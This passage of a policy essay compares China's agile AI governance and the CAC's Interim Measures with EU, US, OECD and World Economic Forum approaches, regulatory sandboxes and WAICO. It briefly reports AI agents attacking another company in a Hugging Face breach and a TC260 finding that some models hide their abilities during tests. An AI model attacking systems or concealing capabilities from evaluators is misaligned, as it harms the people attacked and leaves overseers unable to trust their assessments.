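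Some Chinese companies are already heading towards the stage Xue wants to avoid. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's engineers might still supervise such a model closely, so the ambition does not prove that the company would exceed Xue's limit, but the Interim Measures do not set that limit.

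The political signals are mixed. In November 2026, the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival, but it did not call for slower development. Two months earlier, the foreign ministry had dismissed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, as "fearmongering". The essay proposed slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) points out that Amodei had also called for tighter chip controls on China, and that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with what the essay said about China. Many Chinese specialists doubted Amodei's motives or whether the plan could work. In conversation, though, some influential policy advisers were interested in slowing development as one response to frontier risks.

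### What a binding rule would need

Defenders of agile governance can reply that China would make a binding rule soon after a serious warning. The Interim Measures give them some support, since they came into force eight and a half months after the release of ChatGPT. Xue's case for incomplete rules also helps them, because a regulator that need not wait until it fully understands a technology can act on a danger that researchers still disagree about.

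This defence depends on a warning accident that is small enough to survive and public enough for officials to hear about. The Hugging Face breach was both, partly because the agents attacked another company, which disclosed it. The CAC might never learn of a similar accident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory. ChinaFile describes one remedy, a model AI law by scholars connected with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It would require systems for whistleblowers, with a penalty of at least twelve months' wages for companies that retaliate against them, and would require providers of AI agents to offer a way to shut them down. An agency rule would be quicker, because scholars' drafts sometimes lead to laws in China, but slowly. An expert draft on personal information from 2019 preceded the final law by two years.

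Such a rule would need a trigger based on what a model can do, wherever the developer uses it. The trigger might be the ability to carry out a long cyberattack unaided, or to do most of the work of training a successor. Framework 3.0 partly meets this need. It grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The level of intelligence could serve as a trigger, but the model Xue should worry about most, a powerful one that a few engineers use in private, might score low on scale.

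The rule would also have to require tests before release, and before a laboratory gives a powerful model wide freedom internally. Evaluators would need access to more than the finished product, since TC260 itself reports that some models hide their abilities during tests. Triolo notes that serious evaluation requires access to a model's internal workings and to saved versions from its training. A company will not readily give a competitor that access, so the evaluator would need legal authority and some independence from the industry.

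Finally, officials would need the power to halt training, internal use or publication. This power conflicts with agile governance's preference for light tools, but it is compatible with revisable rules. A regulator could start with a strict threshold and relax it as the evidence improved. Stopping a safe model by mistake would delay its developer by some months, but if a loose threshold allowed a dangerous model to be released, tightening the rules later would not recover the weights.

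Officials may gain part of this power for other reasons. Graylin cites reports from July 2026 that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones, although laboratory leaders said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Such limits would add a check before publication. The CAC could adapt this export check to safety, much as it adapted its algorithm registry, by assessing a model's danger as well as its value.

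## How does it compare with Western models, and can it be adopted abroad?

Other governments also face the pacing problem, and several have tried to solve it without copying China. The table compares China's practice with four alternatives. The American approach has two rows because the federal government and the states work so differently.

| Model | Who makes the rule | Speed | What prompts revision | Who can challenge it | Who takes part |
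|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's agency rules | The CAC, usually with other agencies | Months | New products, visible problems, changes in Party priorities | Companies on paper, though they seldom sue | Agencies, large companies, scholars |
| World Economic Forum's participatory version | Governments, with companies and civil society | No fixed pace | Results of small trials | Depends on the country | Companies, civil society, citizens |
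| OECD-style adaptive regulation | The usual national authorities | Depends on the country | Planned monitoring and evaluation | National courts | Regulators, companies, the public |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Years for the Act, months for codes under it | Scheduled reviews, plus some updates by the Commission alone | Companies, in EU and national courts | Member states, companies, civil society, scientists |
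| US federal measures | Mostly the president and agencies, as Congress has passed no general AI law | Weeks or months | A new president or new priorities | Courts, and Congress by passing a law | Varies with the measure |
| US state laws | State legislatures | Often one or two years | A new bill | Courts, including in suits by the federal government | Legislators, companies, campaigners |

### Participation, evidence and binding duties

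The Forum's version, as written, is the most open to participation. Mergenthale, Landale and Guthrie, who work for the Forum, trace it in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance* to a 2015 Forum paper that adapted a manifesto for software developers and included "participation over control" among its principles. They want officials to involve citizens as well as companies, and mention people's juries as one method. Officials would also test cheap, low-risk versions of a policy, measure the effects and improve it before extending it.

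Xue reverses that order, applying the incomplete rule to the whole market first and improving it later. Xue's partnership is also narrower, since it joins the government to the companies it regulates and gives ordinary users no particular role. However, the Forum has never had to enforce its version, and inviting more people does not guarantee balance. The chair of the council behind the 2015 paper ran BSA, a trade association for software companies.

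In its 2021 recommendation on agile regulatory governance, the OECD mainly advises governments to plan from the start how they will evaluate a rule, so that revision doesn't depend on a scandal. Xue also uses the word "adaptive", but with a different meaning. In I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a transcript of Xue's answers to the American senator Bernie Sanders, Xue described China as learning by doing. It wrote principles, then basic laws on data and networks, then rules for each new technology. This sequence of legislation does not oblige the CAC to find out whether a rule worked.

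The EU Act goes further than China's rules on frontier AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test for such risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Training compute is a rough guide to danger, but the Act at least attaches duties to the model itself, whereas China's Interim Measures attach them to services offered to the public.

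California also regulates developers directly. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and summarise for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models. It also protects whistleblowers. Each developer writes its own framework, so the law relies more on disclosure than on safety standards. But it does cover internal use, which China's binding AI rules mostly don't.

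### Three months against three years

The CAC finalised the Interim Measures about three months after releasing its draft in April 2023, and they entered into force about four months after the draft. The EU Act took about thirty-nine months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, so China was roughly ten times as fast.

That figure compares an agency rule with a statute. The Interim Measures have 24 articles, cover one kind of service and borrow their penalties from existing laws. The EU Act has 113 articles, applies in 27 countries, created new regulators and set its own fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A directly elected parliament and the member states' governments both had to approve it. An agency can issue a rule without that approval because the rule does less and relies on laws a legislature has already passed.

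Fairer comparisons give mixed results. The EU's closest equivalent to a text issued quickly by an agency is the code of practice for general-purpose models. Its first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final version in July 2025, about eight months later. The match is imperfect because the code is voluntary and the Interim Measures are binding, but on this comparison China was only two to three times as fast.

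China has been no faster at passing statutes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that the State Council's legislative plan for 2023, published that June, already listed a draft AI law. Three and a half years later there was still no public draft, and the EU's AI Act took less time than that to pass. China may not have been hurrying, since its agencies were already filling the gap.

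The EU's slowness was also useful. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. A rule issued quickly in 2021 would have needed an early amendment. Xue could reasonably reply that the late addition proves the point about pacing, because the technology changed while the EU was still deliberating. That is also right, since the EU nearly missed the most important development in the field.

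Statutes can also be changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and negotiators agreed the following May to move the main date from August 2026 to December 2027. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and postponed it in 2025. In both places, as with the CAC's April draft, politicians changed a rule before it took effect. They were responding to objections about cost and readiness. None of these changes drew on evidence about harm, and all of them eased the demands on companies.

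The closest American equivalent of a CAC rule is the executive order, which also needs no vote in a legislature. President Biden issued a long one on AI in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. An office that can make a rule quickly on its own can also abandon it quickly. China does not change governments by election, but companies there face a similar problem when the leadership's priorities shift.

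### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox also lets officials act before they fully understand a technology, but it exposes fewer companies to their mistakes than agile rule-making does. An incomplete national rule applies to every company at once, including those that never had a chance to comment. A sandbox is a trial with an end date, in which officials closely watch a few companies that applied to take part, so the damage from bad terms is smaller and easier to find.

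The EU Act provides for early learning through AI sandboxes, and each member state must set up at least one, alone or with others. Companies develop and test a system there under a plan agreed with the authority, and receive an exit report they can use to show that they comply with the Act. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it must still compensate anyone its system harms. The agreement of May 2026 moved the deadline for setting up the sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

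China's best trials are in autonomous driving. As Wang and colleagues describe, Beijing and Shanghai wrote rules for road tests, and three national ministries issued common testing standards in 2018. In 2021 the ministries allowed demonstration services that carried passengers and freight. Shenzhen's law on autonomous vehicles, the first full local one, took effect in August 2022, and a national pilot for market access followed in 2023. By August 2024 the authorities had issued more than 16,000 test permits and opened more than 32,000 kilometres of road. The chapter on autonomous vehicles in the draft road safety law followed in August 2026.

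The trials are a better example of learning than the Interim Measures, and they took eight years. Officials could count crashes, compare cities and expand permission in stages. Cities competed to attract the industry and had reasons to report success, so the trials were not pure sandboxes. Still, they suggest that China learns most about a technology when it moves more slowly than Xue's doctrine recommends.

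Finance is a less successful case. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, began supervised trials of financial technology in Beijing in late 2019. Automated investment advisers had no such trial stage. Wang and colleagues report that these advisers appeared in 2014 and spread quickly under loose rules. Regulators tightened the requirements after repeated failures in the years following 2016. They have since shut nearly all the advisers run by independent companies and strictly limited those run by banks. A small trial might have exposed the problems while few customers stood to lose money.

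Sandboxes also have limits. The companies that apply may be more careful than the rest, and officials who have worked with a company for months may become reluctant to fail it. A trial also works only if somebody can stop it, which is easy with forty cars on marked roads but much harder with a model whose weights are already public.

### Xue's audience abroad

Xue has spent years explaining to foreigners how China governs AI, largely through I-AIIG. Universities in Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong co-hosted the institute's 2025 forum in Melbourne, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025). Xue chaired the plenary session, whose speakers included Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for work on AI safety. Nearly 100 experts attended the two-day event, according to Tsinghua University. I-AIIG also receives foreign officials, such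 as the Swedish deputy director general Hans-Christian Hagman.

Xue's most prominent foreign audience was in Washington, where Sanders convened a public discussion on existential risks from AI with Xue, Zeng Yi, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. The institute dates the event to 30 April 2026, but the note introducing Xue's published speech dates it to May. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that it took place on the evening of 29 April in Washington, with Xue and Zeng joining by video at seven the next morning in China, which explains most of the discrepancy.

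Xue told Sanders that international efforts were "fragmented" and less effective than they should be, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem and geopolitics. Xue suggested that the United States and China work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Xue also rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries.

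Xue also used the occasion to explain agile governance, saying that officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests". This exception makes the doctrine easier to reconcile with strict rules for frontier AI, but it also gives officials back much of the discretion that light tools might have limited, since they decide what counts as a clear danger.

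The invitation was controversial. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised the inclusion of Chinese scientists. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with each other. Fox News drew attention to the state-backed expert committee that Xue chairs.

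Xue's official position helps explain both the invitation and the suspicion. Xue is a counsellor to the State Council, according to the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan*. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* also lists seats on that UN forum's leadership panel and on a UN committee of experts on public administration. The St. Gallen Symposium's *Prof. Xue Lan* mentions an OECD advisory group on science and technology. A foreign official who talks to Xue can hope the message will reach decision-makers in Beijing, which few independent critics of Chinese policy could offer.

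The same position limits what Xue can say. Xue told Sanders that China's system "still has weaknesses and problems", but named none. In the *People's Daily* interview translated by Pekingnology, Xue called Xi's vision and foresight "truly remarkable" and said the Party "does not take a rigid approach". Xue is therefore a well-informed advocate, and a test of whether the rules work has to come from other sources. But Xue does not only repeat official lines. In the 2024 *Science* article, Xue and other experts argued that governments should be ready to license powerful AI and even halt its development, which goes well beyond guidelines and nudges, and beyond anything in China's binding rules.

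### Words, members and policies

In an interview on the Party newspaper's theory page, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, Xue said that agile governance, as advocated by China, had received close international attention. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai promised to "pursue agile governance", but this is weak evidence of foreign opinion because China hosts the conference.

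The UN's call for "agile" governance in 2024 does not by itself show Chinese influence, because people in the UN, the Forum and the OECD attend each other's meetings and borrow each other's vocabulary. The Forum had been using the term since 2015, and the OECD had put it in a formal recommendation in 2021. The UN's public administration website carries the chapter by Mergenthale and colleagues, with the Forum's definition in full. Chinese influence is also possible, since Xue sits on the UN's committee in the same field.

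Xue supported both the UN's Global Dialogue and its scientific panel, as did many governments and scholars. I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) records Xue's contribution in March 2026 to preparations for the Dialogue, which met in Geneva that July.

WAICO is a more distinctly Chinese achievement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Five more countries joined the 29 original signatories on 31 July, and the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported 38 founding members by 9 November. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November.

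No major Western democracy was among WAICO's original signatories. Graylin and colleagues interpret this in two ways. WAICO may be a rival to the UN, meant to establish Chinese standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. Or it may complement the UN, since both aim to give poorer countries training, data and computing power. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO as a rival, but that in practice it complements the UN.

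Xue calls the idea that WAICO would replace the UN "a complete misconception", and says the UN supplies legitimacy while the new body turns ideas into action. This is in slight tension with Xue's complaint in the theory-page interview that overlapping international bodies had left countries in a "maze of rules", since WAICO adds another body. It could still be useful if it sticks to practical help, which most of its members seem to want. Graylin reports that governments making submissions to the UN dialogue put capacity building first, while most non-governmental groups put safety first.

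Joining WAICO does not mean adopting agile governance. The ministry's summary of the agreement refers to beneficial, safe and fair development but does not mention incomplete rules or partnership with companies. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both signed the agreement, but each had passed a general AI law in late 2025, and so differed from China on the main question of legislative design. It is hard to find a foreign government that has changed its rules because Xue or I-AIIG persuaded it to.

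Individual measures may spread more easily than the doctrine of agile governance. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's public policy school, told a forum reported by 富 that governments drafting their own rules study China's and borrow selectively. Labelling AI-generated content is a good candidate because a country can adopt a technical standard without China's censorship. Similar rules wouldn't prove borrowing, though, since the EU AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Adoption would also require foreign platforms to recognise Chinese marks and foreign regulators to trust Chinese test reports.

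### Does it depend on China's political system?

Kuo asked Xue whether other countries can borrow China's model or whether it is too rooted in China to transplant. There is a good case for the second answer. The CAC is quick partly because it needs no legislative vote, it seldom faces lawsuits, and the Party can settle disputes between ministries. In a country with strong courts, a company told to spread "positive energy" would sue and probably win.

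Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the framework China promotes abroad emphasises sovereignty and state control, gives little attention to non-governmental actors and makes no commitments on rights such as access to information. A government that wants more control over its citizens could copy the registry and the pre-launch checks but ignore the partnership. Its officials would then have discretion without the pressure that large companies exert on officials in China.

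The opposite case starts with the fact that democracies also delegate. Legislatures let financial and medical regulators write detailed rules, and the EU lets the Commission adjust parts of the AI Act. Britain's financial regulator opened its sandbox in 2016, before China's central bank began its own trials. Legislatures can also be fairly quick. California's frontier AI law went from introduction to signature in under nine months in 2025. The effort took about twenty months counting from an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but that is still well short of the three years the EU took to pass the AI Act.

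Cheng and Lim, and separately Chen and Xu, found that China's own rule-making is also less top-down than it looks. A country can adopt consultation, a public register and early guidance without one-party rule, but it needs officials with technical knowledge and companies willing to share information. Many of WAICO's poorer members may lack these, whatever their political system.

A democracy could adopt much of China's method but would have to give up some of its speed. Its legislature would first need to pass a law saying what the agency may regulate and what penalties it may impose. The agency would have to give reasons for its decisions, defend them in court and publish the evidence behind each revision of a rule. Companies would then have a better idea of what a rule required, and could challenge an official who reinterpreted it without changing its text.
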